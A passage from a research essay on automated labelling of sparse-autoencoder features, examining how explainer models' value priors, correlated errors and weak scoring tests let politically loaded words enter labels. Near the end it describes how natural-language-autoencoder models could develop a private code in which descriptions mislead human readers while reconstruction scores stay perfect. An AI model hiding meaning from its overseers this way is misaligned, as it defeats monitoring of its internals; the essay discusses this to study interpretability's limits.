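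Scores can also change when labels barely do. For a Pythia-160M feature, five random draws of examples gave almost identical labels about algebraic equations, but simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The team suspects that the passages used for scoring caused the variation. So neither a changed score nor a stable one is good evidence of whether two explainers agree.

One comparison suggests that explainers have their own labeling tendencies. Labels that the same explainer wrote from different examples were more alike (0.89 and 0.88) than labels that two explainers wrote from the same examples. Style and length probably account for some of this similarity, and the embeddings can't separate style from a moral preference.

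### Are political features worse?

There seems to be no published comparison of explainer disagreement on political and ordinary features. Van der Ben and colleagues drew their features at random and didn't report political ones separately. A pair of conflicting political labels doesn't by itself show that politics caused the conflict, because explainers can also describe ordinary features in very different ways, as they did with the labels about headings and assembly language. Disagreement might still be greater for political features, since there are more competing terms for a militant group than for a punctuation mark.

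A fair comparison would match political and ordinary features on how often they are active, and give every explainer the same examples. It would also have each explainer label the same feature several times, to measure how often its own labels differ. People would need to sort the disagreements by kind, because a harmless synonym and a change from "militant" to "extremist" would affect an average similarity score in much the same way.

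### Consensus as a substitute for a right answer

If no right answer is available, researchers can look for the label that several explainers agree on. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool based on this idea. The approach follows qualitative research in the social sciences, where several people code the same interview and check whether they reached the same reading. The tool displays labels by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B, along with scores for each label and a measure of consensus.

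Kim and colleagues gave Llama twenty examples per feature, five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity, but took the GPT and Gemini labels from Neuronpedia, where those models had received different inputs. Any disagreement between Llama and the other two could come from this difference. DECODE's labels are therefore a poor test of how much explainers differ, though the tool can still help someone inspect a feature.

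To calculate consensus, the software splits every label into phrases, turns the phrases into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, which it divides equally among its phrases, so that a long label doesn't count for more than a short one. With N explainers, the score of cluster k is

S_k = (E_k − 1)/(N − 1) × W_k

where E_k is the number of explainers with a phrase in the cluster and W_k is the total weight of its phrases. The consensus score for the feature is the sum of the cluster scores divided by N:

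S = (S_1 + S_2 + …)/N

Suppose three explainers label a feature "militant groups", "extremist groups" and "resistance groups". They agree on the topic, but "extremist" is a term of condemnation and "resistance" tends to imply approval. Each label is a single phrase with weight 1. If the software puts all three in one cluster, then E = 3 and W = 3, so the cluster scores (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) × 3 = 3, and the consensus is 3/3 = 1. This is the highest possible score, even though people on opposite sides of a war would not accept the three labels as equivalent.

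The consensus score for these three labels depends heavily on how similar two phrases must be to share a cluster. If "resistance groups" forms its own cluster, that cluster scores zero because only one explainer contributed to it. The other two labels share a cluster that scores (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) × 2 = 1, so the consensus falls to 1/3. If all three phrases are in separate clusters, the consensus is zero, and if all three share one cluster, it is perfect.

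Grammar also affects the score, because an evaluation in a separate phrase lowers it, while the same evaluation in an adjective may not. Suppose one explainer writes "militant groups, described as dangerous fanatics", the other two write "militant groups", and the software splits the longer label into two phrases. The shared cluster then has a weight of 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, the phrase about fanatics scores nothing, and the consensus is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. DECODE also summarizes each cluster by displaying its most central phrase. In the example with a single cluster, the summary would be "militant groups", "extremist groups" or "resistance groups", and a user who read only the summary would not see that the explainers had chosen different words.

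Kim and colleagues tested the tool with three interpretability researchers, who each spent about two hours sorting the features into five categories. Each researcher assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features, and software extended their judgments to the rest. In the resulting totals, 45 to 51 percent of features were in the well-explained category and 43 to 46 percent were in a category for features with no coherent pattern. If the second figure is roughly right, explainers often disagree because the features have no definite pattern to describe.

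Both percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Each expert's labels, as extended by the software, scored 0.37 to 0.41, hardly better than the 0.36 of a simple rule based on automated scores. The labels the experts made by hand scored much higher, at 0.60 to 0.65, and combining all three experts gave 0.62.

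The case study also found that consensus can influence the person checking it. One expert read the consensus phrase "missing" before looking at a feature's examples, searched for that idea, found few matches and judged the labels inadequate. After looking more closely, the expert found phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed two more judgments this way, while the two experts who began with the examples reversed none. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend reading the examples first. Someone who has already read "extremist groups" may find it hard to think of another description.

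None of the five categories fits a label that gets the topic right and adds a disputed evaluation. One category covers labels that miss the context, including the tone of the examples, but a judgment added by the explainer is not an omission. An expert who shares the judgment would probably call the feature well explained.

### When models make the same mistakes

Agreement between explainer models is persuasive when they reach it independently, but language models learn from much of the same text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between explainers may reflect shared biases. The best measurements of this problem come from studies of models that answer questions or judge other models' answers, not from studies of feature labels.

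*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong options to choose from, models that guessed at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The models tested agreed substantially more often. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and, more worryingly, for more accurate models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated what this does to the value of a panel. Their models judged which of two responses was better, and the researchers compared the verdicts with reference answers. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel provides about as much statistical information as

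n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When ρ is 0, ten judges are worth ten. When it is 1, they are worth one. The errors of ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, the correlation was 0.56, so the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4 judges. Each of these models was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all of them tended to fail on the same questions.

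Larger panels don't help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

Choosing explainers from different companies is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

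FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, and found that models' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If two models each accept a fifth of false claims, they would both accept 9.8 percent of those claims at the first correlation and 8.2 percent at the second, compared with 4 percent if their errors were independent. In the study's data, pairing models from different families lowered false agreement from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of classifier but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. How often each model was wrong affected false agreement more than which family it came from.

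Hossain and colleagues also found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Mixing leading models with weaker open-weight ones worked better, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, although its majority verdicts on one test were slightly less accurate than those of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, but it used only 46 shared questions and its result wasn't statistically significant.

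These numbers don't transfer directly to explainers. Writing a label is a different task from choosing between two answers, and many labelling projects use smaller models than the ones in the 1.4-judge panel. The studies also count errors against a right answer, which the evaluative part of a label may not have. Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without right answers by looking for pairs of models that both accept a claim and its opposite. But that kind of check would not flag two explainers that call every militant group extremist, because neither contradicts itself.

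GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini both used the word "extremist" for feature 5880. They come from the same company and probably learned the word from many of the same news reports. Their agreement is some evidence that the feature is active on text about groups that people often call extremist, which anyone could test on new passages. But it is very little evidence that the word is fair to those groups, because both models would probably have used it either way.

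## How an explainer's own values enter a label

If both models would have written "extremist" either way, the word came from something already in the models. An explainer may prefer some moral or political descriptions before it sees any evidence, and this preference is its value prior. In statistics, a prior is the probability of something before new evidence comes in. A short calculation with priors shows when an explainer's values can determine a label and when the examples will outweigh them.

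### Labelling as inference

Imagine that an explainer gives every possible label a probability and writes the most probable one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then gives

P(label | examples) ∝ P(examples | label) × P(label)

The left side is the probability of the label once the explainer has read the examples. P(examples | label) is the fit, or how probable such examples would be if the label were correct. P(label) is the prior. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so only the relative size of the products matters.

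Suppose a feature is active on news reports about climate campaigners who block roads and damage pipelines. Two possible labels are "direct-action protest", with a fit of 0.30, and "extremism", with a fit of 0.25 (all numbers are invented). Explainers A and B agree on how well each label fits but have different priors.

| Label | Fit | A's prior | A's product | B's prior | B's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
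| Direct-action protest | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Extremism | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Leaving other labels aside, A gives "extremism" a probability of 0.15/(0.06 + 0.15), or 71 percent. B gives "direct-action protest" a probability of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.05), or 78 percent. The examples slightly favour "direct-action protest", but A writes "extremism" without having misread anything.

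After reading the examples, A's odds on one label against another are its prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the labels' fits. Here that ratio is 0.30/0.25, or 1.2 to 1 in favour of "direct-action protest". A's prior odds are 3 to 1 against that label, so A would switch to it only if the ratio were above 3.

Now suppose most of the examples are about sit-ins and hunger strikes, which few people would call extremism, and the evidence favours "direct-action protest" by 20 to 1. A's odds become 20 × 1/3, or about 6.7 to 1, a probability of 87 percent. B's become 20 × 3, or 60 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. Both explainers write "direct-action protest" despite their opposite priors.

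Weak evidence can also add up. If each example independently favoured "direct-action protest" by 1.2 to 1, seven examples would be enough to change A's label, because 1.2⁷ is about 3.6. Forty examples, the number in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, would favour it by almost 1,500 to 1. Real examples are less independent, since many may come from similar articles, but more and better-chosen examples should still reduce the effect of an explainer's prior. Close negatives, texts that resemble the examples but don't activate the feature, can also help.

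More examples don't help an explainer choose between two labels that fit equally well. If "militant groups" and "extremist groups" cover exactly the same passages, the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many examples the explainer reads, so its choice depends entirely on its prior. Priors shaped by its values therefore matter most for the evaluative part of a label. An explainer that gets the topic wrong will usually find examples that don't fit its label, but it may never find any that count against a disputed judgement it has added.

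### Where real explainers differ from the model

Real explainers write a label one word at a time, rather than working through a list of labels with a probability for each. The wording of the request, including sample answers like the one about idioms, affects what they write.

The label also depends on how the pipeline picks words. If it always takes the most probable continuation, A will write "extremism" every time, and a 71 percent preference will look absolute in the published labels. If it samples from A's probabilities, A will write "direct-action protest" in about three runs out of ten. Either way, a reader who sees only one label per feature can't tell a slight preference from a strong one.

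Values may also affect the fit, which is a more serious problem than their effect on the prior. An explainer that treats damage to a pipeline as violence will also rate "extremism" as a better fit for the reports. A and B would then differ on what the evidence supports, and more examples of the same kind could widen the disagreement.

A value prior can also come from how often words occur together in a language model's training data, without anything like a political opinion. For example, "extremist group" may be a more common phrase in the news than "militant group". The label and its effect on a reader would be the same either way.

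### When expectations override the evidence

A language model's prior expectations can distort its account of internal activity. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Patchscopes, a method in which a model describes its own internal activity. The researcher gives the model a phrase such as "Here is a purple broccoli" and copies its internal activity at the word "broccoli", then asks "The color of x is green or purple?" with the copied activity in place of x. If the activity carries the information that this broccoli is purple, a faithful answer is "purple", but the models often answered "green", the usual color of broccoli.

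Gong and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, comparing items for which the model had a clear favourite colour with items for which it had none. Faithful answers were 18.84 percent less common on average when the model had a favourite, and the drop ranged from 11.84 to 28.47 percent across the models.

The team also wrote questions about gender, culture and age, such as whether a person in some occupation is "he" or "she". These topics are closer to contested concepts, and the results were sometimes worse. Llama 3 8B gave the answer that matched the context 23 percent of the time for colour, 67 percent for age, 10 percent for culture and never for gender.

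Word frequencies explain part of this. In the smallest model, the odds of a bias rose by a factor of about nine with each standard deviation increase in how much more often a noun appeared with its usual colour. Frequency was still a poor predictor for individual items, separating biased from unbiased ones with a score of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The proposed remedy is to measure the prior and subtract it. Gong and colleagues ask the same question with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the copied activity, which reveals what the model would say without the context. They then adjust the model's output. For a choice between two answers, the adjustment amounts to

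corrected odds = (odds with the activity)^(1+α) / (odds without it)^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. On the colour task, it raised Llama 3 8B's share of faithful answers from 23 to 56 percent. That is less impressive than it looks, because a coin toss between the two colours would score 50. The right answer in these items was also always the one the model disfavoured, so a method that simply leaned against the model's expectations would do well even if it read nothing from the activity.

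In the invented example, explainer A's odds on "direct-action protest" were 1/3 before it saw the examples and 0.4 after. With α = 1, the formula gives corrected odds of 0.4²/(1/3), or 0.48, so A still writes "extremism". A would change its label only if α were above 5, and the strongest correction in the range that Gong and colleagues recommend as stable is 4. If the two labels fit the examples equally well, the odds stay at 1/3, and the corrected odds are (1/3)²/(1/3), or 1/3. The correction amplifies the effect of the evidence, so it can't remove a preference between "militant" and "extremist" when the evidence doesn't favour either.

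These experiments don't concern feature labels directly. Patchscopes works from internal activity, whereas the usual explainer reads text containing the word "purple". A written word should be harder to overlook, so the effect may well be smaller for ordinary labels.

### Errors in annotating political text

No known experiment directly measures political slant in feature labels. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which language models annotate political text, sorting posts into categories such as "hate speech" or "against abortion". In both annotation and feature labelling, a model reads text and chooses a description, but an annotator gets a fixed list of categories and one text at a time.

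Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three 7-billion-parameter models on six tasks involving tweets and compared their answers with existing human annotations. The table gives the error rates on the two tasks with a harmful category, for prompts containing only the task instructions.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Non-hateful tweets flagged | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets flagged |
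|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr was very reluctant to call a tweet offensive, while Mistral and Qwen called most non-hateful tweets hate speech. If the three models behaved this way as explainers, a feature active on angry posts about immigration might get the label "heated debate" from Zephyr and "hate speech" from the others. But Mistral and Qwen over-applied only the hate speech category. They missed offensive tweets at a higher rate than they wrongly flagged inoffensive ones. A general tendency to judge harshly can't explain that difference, so a value prior would have to be specific to a particular word.

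Totals can hide these errors. Zephyr classed 43.0 percent of the tweets as hate speech, which matched the true share, but it caught only 68.4 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the rest (0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 ≈ 0.43). Similarly, an explainer could attach "extremism" to a plausible number of features but choose the wrong ones.

The third relevant task was to classify each of 280 tweets as for abortion, against it or neither. Human annotators labeled 67.5 percent of the tweets "against", while Zephyr labeled only 27.9 percent that way and the other two models 43.9 percent each. The models labeled many of the "against" tweets they missed as "neither", a pattern Kotte calls neutrality bias.

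The models may have understated opposition because they favour abortion rights, but there are at least two other explanations. Random mistakes shrink the largest category, here the opposed tweets, because it has the most tweets to lose. A model that guessed at random among the three answers would class only a third of the tweets as opposed. The models may also assign a stance only when a tweet is more explicit than the human annotators required. Testing the models on tweets by mostly pro-choice authors would help separate these explanations. If they understated support by as much, the cause would be random mistakes or this stricter threshold rather than a preference for one side.

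A cautious explainer would affect feature labels even if it favored neither side, because it would leave the stance out of the label. GPT-4o mini's label for feature 7463 named both sides of the abortion debate, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's named only one. The newer label may be more accurate, or it may reflect the drift towards neutrality that Kotte found in other models.

Kotte also tried three other prompts, and none fixed the problem. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9 to 37.1 percent. Letting it reason briefly before answering raised the estimate to 53.9 percent, which was the best result for any model but still 13.6 points too low. The three models differ in both their original training data and their later training, so the study can't show which caused the errors. The human annotations may also be slanted.

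### How annotation errors change conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of what happens when researchers rely on such annotations. The team repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The title refers to p-hacking, the statistical abuse in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. Here the researcher can change the annotating model or its prompt instead.

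For each hypothesis, the team checked whether the models' annotations led to the same statistical conclusion as the human ones. Annotations from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and those from the smallest models did so half the time. The error rate was 5 percent for detecting humour but above 65 percent in some set-ups for classifying political ideology and framing. Those two tasks are the closest to labelling a contested concept.

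A dishonest researcher could also often get a false result by choosing a particular model and prompt. At least one of the tested combinations produced a significant result for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 68.3 percent of the real effects.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the models' values. The most common error was missing a real difference, which random noise in the annotations would tend to cause. Baumann and colleagues found no link between how much human annotators agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions, so disputes over what words mean are probably not the main cause.

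Research based on feature labels may have the same weakness. Suppose someone compares two language models by counting the features whose labels mention extremism. The counts depend on how readily the explainer uses that word. If it uses the word more readily for one side's activists, the comparison could rank the two models in the wrong order. Using the same explainer for both models removes part of the problem, but this tendency could still affect the counts unequally if one model has more features for that side's texts.

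### The political leanings of language models

If explainers do have value priors, research on models' political opinions might predict their direction. Most of this research finds that models lean left. In one of the larger recent studies, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models could only vote "for" or "against", except on the Spanish motions, where they could also abstain.

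To compare the models with parties, the team used political scientists' ratings of each party on an economic scale from left to right and a cultural scale from libertarian to traditional. The team derived a formula that predicts parties' ratings from their votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The formula placed the models on the economic centre-left in the Netherlands, closer to the progressive parties in Norway, and between the moderate left and the centre in Spain.

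The Dutch result was less clearly progressive on the cultural scale. The progressive parties scored about 1 or 2, while the models scored about 5 or 6, close to moderate and mildly traditional parties. The method may partly explain this, since a model that voted at random would probably also score near the middle, and one that usually answered "for" would resemble whichever parties support the most motions.

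*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) addressed part of that problem using the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social issues. It varied the order of the answers so that a model that ignored the content would end up near the centre. The larger instruction-tuned models still mostly landed in the libertarian-left quadrant, while a position near the centre mainly meant that a model had given little usable signal. The paper presents this as a tendency among models that can handle the questions and does not attribute a stable ideology to every model.

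Tam objects that agree-or-disagree tests create part of the political lean they measure. A model that has to agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides. Its answer may be a default that happens to count as progressive on the questionnaire.

Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 84 unfinished sentences to complete, and it consistently presented several perspectives on the political ones. The base version, which had no alignment training, took different sides on different topics. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". Tam's evidence comes from a single small model, but the objection applies to every test that requires a choice, including the one with parliamentary motions.

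The objection is strongest against the claim that language models have political views. It is much less reassuring about labels, because a labelling prompt like Paulo and colleagues' also forces a choice. An explainer can't write "militant or extremist groups, depending on who is speaking". If a model's defaults appear only when it can't hedge, they should appear in labels.

Still, a model's default position on policy questions may have little to do with its word choice. The models that Chen and colleagues tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, clustered tightly on a political map. Yet of these two, only GPT-3.5 Turbo used the word "illegal" when labeling the GPT-2 feature about undocumented immigrants.

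Researchers could test directly for slant with a fairly simple experiment. They would write matched sets of examples in which only the side changes, such as road blockades by climate campaigners and by farmers opposed to fuel taxes. They would tell the explainer that each set came from a feature, ask for a label many times, and count how often words such as "extremism" appeared for each side. Asking for a label with the examples removed would give a rough estimate of the explainer's prior. A consistent difference between the sides would be good evidence of slant, because the tactics and the rest of the wording would be the same.

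### What small and older models leave open

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small, old or both. Kotte's models have 7 billion parameters, and those in the Patchscopes study have at most 8 billion. The newest OpenAI model in the parliamentary study is GPT-4o mini. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

Old models matter because their labels are still in use. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini wrote many of the labels on Neuronpedia. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, which is about the size of the best models in Baumann and colleagues' study.

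More capable explainers should make fewer mistakes about topic and stance. In the inference model, they extract more evidence from the same examples, so the prior has less influence. Wrong conclusions fell from 50 percent with the smallest annotators to 31 percent with the best, which suggests a similar effect. But greater ability doesn't help an explainer choose between two labels that fit the examples equally well. The Political Compass study found a clearer political lean in larger models, which might mean that more capable explainers apply their preferences more consistently.

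### Models that explain themselves

One possible solution is to have the subject model label its own features. An outside explainer imposes its own vocabulary, but the feature belongs to the subject model, so that model's word for it may be the right one. If the subject model groups certain organisations the way people do when they call them extremist, "extremist groups" would accurately describe that grouping, whether or not the grouping is fair. For this to work, the model would need some access to its own internal activity that an outsider lacks, which researchers call privileged access.

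Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested the idea on SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted a feature's direction where a word would normally go and trained the explainer to answer with a label, without giving it any activating examples. Another model then rated how closely each answer matched the feature's existing Neuronpedia label, on a scale up to 100.

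Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 when explaining itself, while Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another company, scored 70.3 on the same features. But the older Llama 3 8B and the Instruct version of Llama 3.1, both close relatives of the subject model, did just as well, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a connection between its activity and the smaller model's. An explainer seems to benefit from having internal activity similar to the subject's, even if it is a different model.

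The main problem for contested concepts is the training data. The explainers learned to reproduce Neuronpedia labels, which other language models had written. If those labels call one side's activists "extremists" and the other side's "protesters", a self-explaining model would probably learn to do the same, and it could score lower for using a more neutral word. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but one result is at least consistent with it. After training, the base and Instruct versions matched the existing labels equally well, even though they behaved very differently in Tam's political tests.

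Other evidence on privileged access is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict how their own answers would change in altered situations, and also trained each to predict the other's changes from the same data. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a similar negative result. Models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than other models' temperatures. Both results concern behaviour rather than features, so they don't contradict Li and colleagues, but they make privileged access look less general.

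Perfect access to its own internal activity would help a model judge how well a label fits one of its features, but the model would still have a prior over words. If that activity doesn't distinguish "militant" from "extremist", examining it more closely won't settle which word to use.

### Learning descriptions without existing labels

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, a newer technique that needs no existing feature labels. One copy of the subject model, the verbalizer, turns a piece of internal activity into a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, uses those paragraphs to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original. The verbalizer normally describes all the activity at one point in a text rather than a single feature.

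The two copies produce nonsense at first, so training begins with text from another model, even though in principle a description could develop from the subject model alone. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and the copies learn from these guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases", which they did not study carefully. They also found that the style of Claude's summaries persists through the rest of training. A preference for certain moral or political words might persist too.

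*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested how much of the initial text carries over. Its experiments trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B on altered versions of Claude's guesses. The autoencoders were somewhat robust to a prevailing sentiment in the guesses. This is mildly encouraging, because a political slant might behave like a sentiment.

The result for factual content was much worse. An autoencoder that started from entirely implausible statements reconstructed the activity almost as well as the others, but 99.3 percent of its statements remained implausible, so training evidently did very little to correct the bad starting point.

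A smaller experiment does involve SAE features. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language*, a LessWrong post, mapped 45 features of a Qwen model into the internal space of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's verbalizer described them much as Qwen's own verbalizer did, judging by a comparison with descriptions of random directions. This similarity is weak evidence that the descriptions are free of an explainer's values, because both verbalizers probably learned from Claude's guesses at the start.

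In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked such descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released and found that between 76 and 93 percent of the claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When they trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

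Still, a judge model that saw only the description could answer questions about the source, such as its topic or sentiment, with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that broad themes were more reliable than details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report training changes that reduce the number of false claims.

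Checking evaluative claims against the source text is of limited use, though. If a verbalizer says a news report is about "extremists" and the report never uses the word, a judge might count the claim as unsupported. But the subject model could have drawn that conclusion itself, in which case the description would be right about the model. The word could equally have come from the verbalizer, and the source text can't show which model it came from.

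Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words in a description mean what a reader takes them to mean. To see why, suppose the verbalizer writes "activist" wherever it would have written "extremist", and the reverse, while the reconstructor swaps the words back before reconstructing. Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but anyone who reads the descriptions as ordinary English gets the wrong word each time.

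Denamganaï also tested how much readers can learn in practice. A judge model had to pick the true account of a conversation from among closely matched false ones. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled evidence and 100 is perfect, the judge scored 12 with the descriptions of Qwen's activity, about 25 with those of Gemma's, and 92 to 100 with the conversation itself.

The verbalizer is unlikely to swap the meanings of two words completely, because it starts out writing ordinary English, and Denamganaï found signs of a private code in only one of the two autoencoders. A value prior can enter a label through a much smaller shift in wording. If a verbalizer writes "extremist" wherever another would write "militant", the reconstructor can learn to treat the two words alike, and nothing in training then corrects the word choice.

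## What activation scores can and cannot check

Ordinary feature labels can at least be tested externally, since a scorer given a label with the wrong topic or stance should mispredict which texts activate the feature. But if the scorer makes the same predictions from "militant" as from "extremist", both labels get the same score.

### Three labels for one feature

Imagine a feature that is active on 50 posts, 48 supporting legal abortion and two supporting gun control, much like the one Tam described as "social justice advocacy on abortion and guns". A scorer receives these posts mixed with 50 random texts and has to say which ones activate the feature. (All the numbers here are invented.)

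With the label "social justice advocacy", the scorer picks out 45 of the active posts, along with five random texts that argue for other progressive causes, such as a rent strike. It is therefore right on 90 of the 100 texts, a score of 0.90. "Left-wing activism" also scores 0.90, because the scorer picks out exactly the same texts. "The abortion debate" scores highest, at 0.96, because the scorer picks out the 48 posts on abortion and only two random texts.

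If we replace the random texts with close negatives (48 posts opposing legal abortion and two opposing gun control), the score for "the abortion debate" falls to 0.50, no better than guessing, because the label fits the opponents' posts as well as the supporters'. The other two labels wrongly match five of the opponents' posts, perhaps ones that quote the other side at length, and still score 0.90.

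| Label | Active posts picked | Random texts picked | Score | Close negatives picked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The abortion debate | 48 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.96 | 48 of 50 | 0.50 |
| Social justice advocacy | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.90 | 5 of 50 | 0.90 |
| Left-wing activism | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.90 | 5 of 50 | 0.90 |

A researcher who tested only on random texts would have chosen the topic label and missed that the feature is active on just one side's posts.

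More texts won't separate "left-wing activism" from "social justice advocacy" if the scorer keeps picking the same texts for both, because a label affects the score only through those picks. A supporter might find the first label dismissive, and an opponent might find the second flattering, but neither reaction changes the score. Philosophers often illustrate this problem with "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which are supposed to apply to all the same animals but have different meanings.

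A score usually should not depend on how a label is worded. When van der Ben and colleagues had a model reword labels without changing their meaning, detection scores stayed much the same, as they should if the test is about the feature. But this also means the score cannot help choose between a neutral word and a condemning one that covers the same texts. It also cannot test whether a label describes the feature's role correctly.

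### Testing labels on harder texts

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, introduced a way to find close negatives for SAE features, which are sentences similar to the active ones that don't activate the feature. They found that these were better at proving labels wrong. They also had the explainer write labels in separate components and refine them over several rounds. They did this to fix labels that were too broad or ignored a feature's multiple meanings, but separate components could also keep a label's topic apart from its stance and evaluation.

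*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an idea of how far scores fall when the inactive passages are harder to distinguish from active ones. It tested labels for 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight subject models, using up to 50 active passages per feature, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder inactive ones that activated another feature with a similar direction. Scores are given as AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a randomly drawn active passage as more likely to be active than a randomly drawn inactive one, with 0.5 being chance.

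When a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model scored them, the average score for the standard autoencoders fell from 0.79 with random negatives to 0.68 with harder ones, a loss of about two fifths of the labels' advantage over chance. When the two models swapped roles, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

These were ordinary features, and a passage that activates a similar feature doesn't necessarily take the opposite side on a political question. To test a political label, someone would have to deliberately choose posts by opponents.

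Random negatives are a weak test because most of them have nothing to do with the label. A label as broad as "stop" can therefore score highly for a feature that is active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such labels as high in recall but low in precision, meaning that they pick out most of the texts where the feature is active but also many where it is not. The study compared feature descriptions with exact search patterns and found that about half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, while the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

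Precision can also be much lower in practice than in a balanced test. In the invented example, "social justice advocacy" matched 90 percent of active posts and 10 percent of random texts. If the feature is active on one text in a thousand, a collection of 100,000 texts contains 100 active ones. The label would match 90 of the active texts and about 9,990 of the inactive ones. A company that used the label as a description of what the feature detects would expect the feature to be active on all 10,080 or so, and would be right about fewer than one in a hundred.

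Generating new texts that fit a label can also show whether the label is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia describes as instructions for web development. Texts generated from that description never activated the feature. It seems to concern the programming language Dart, and texts generated from this narrower description activated it strongly.

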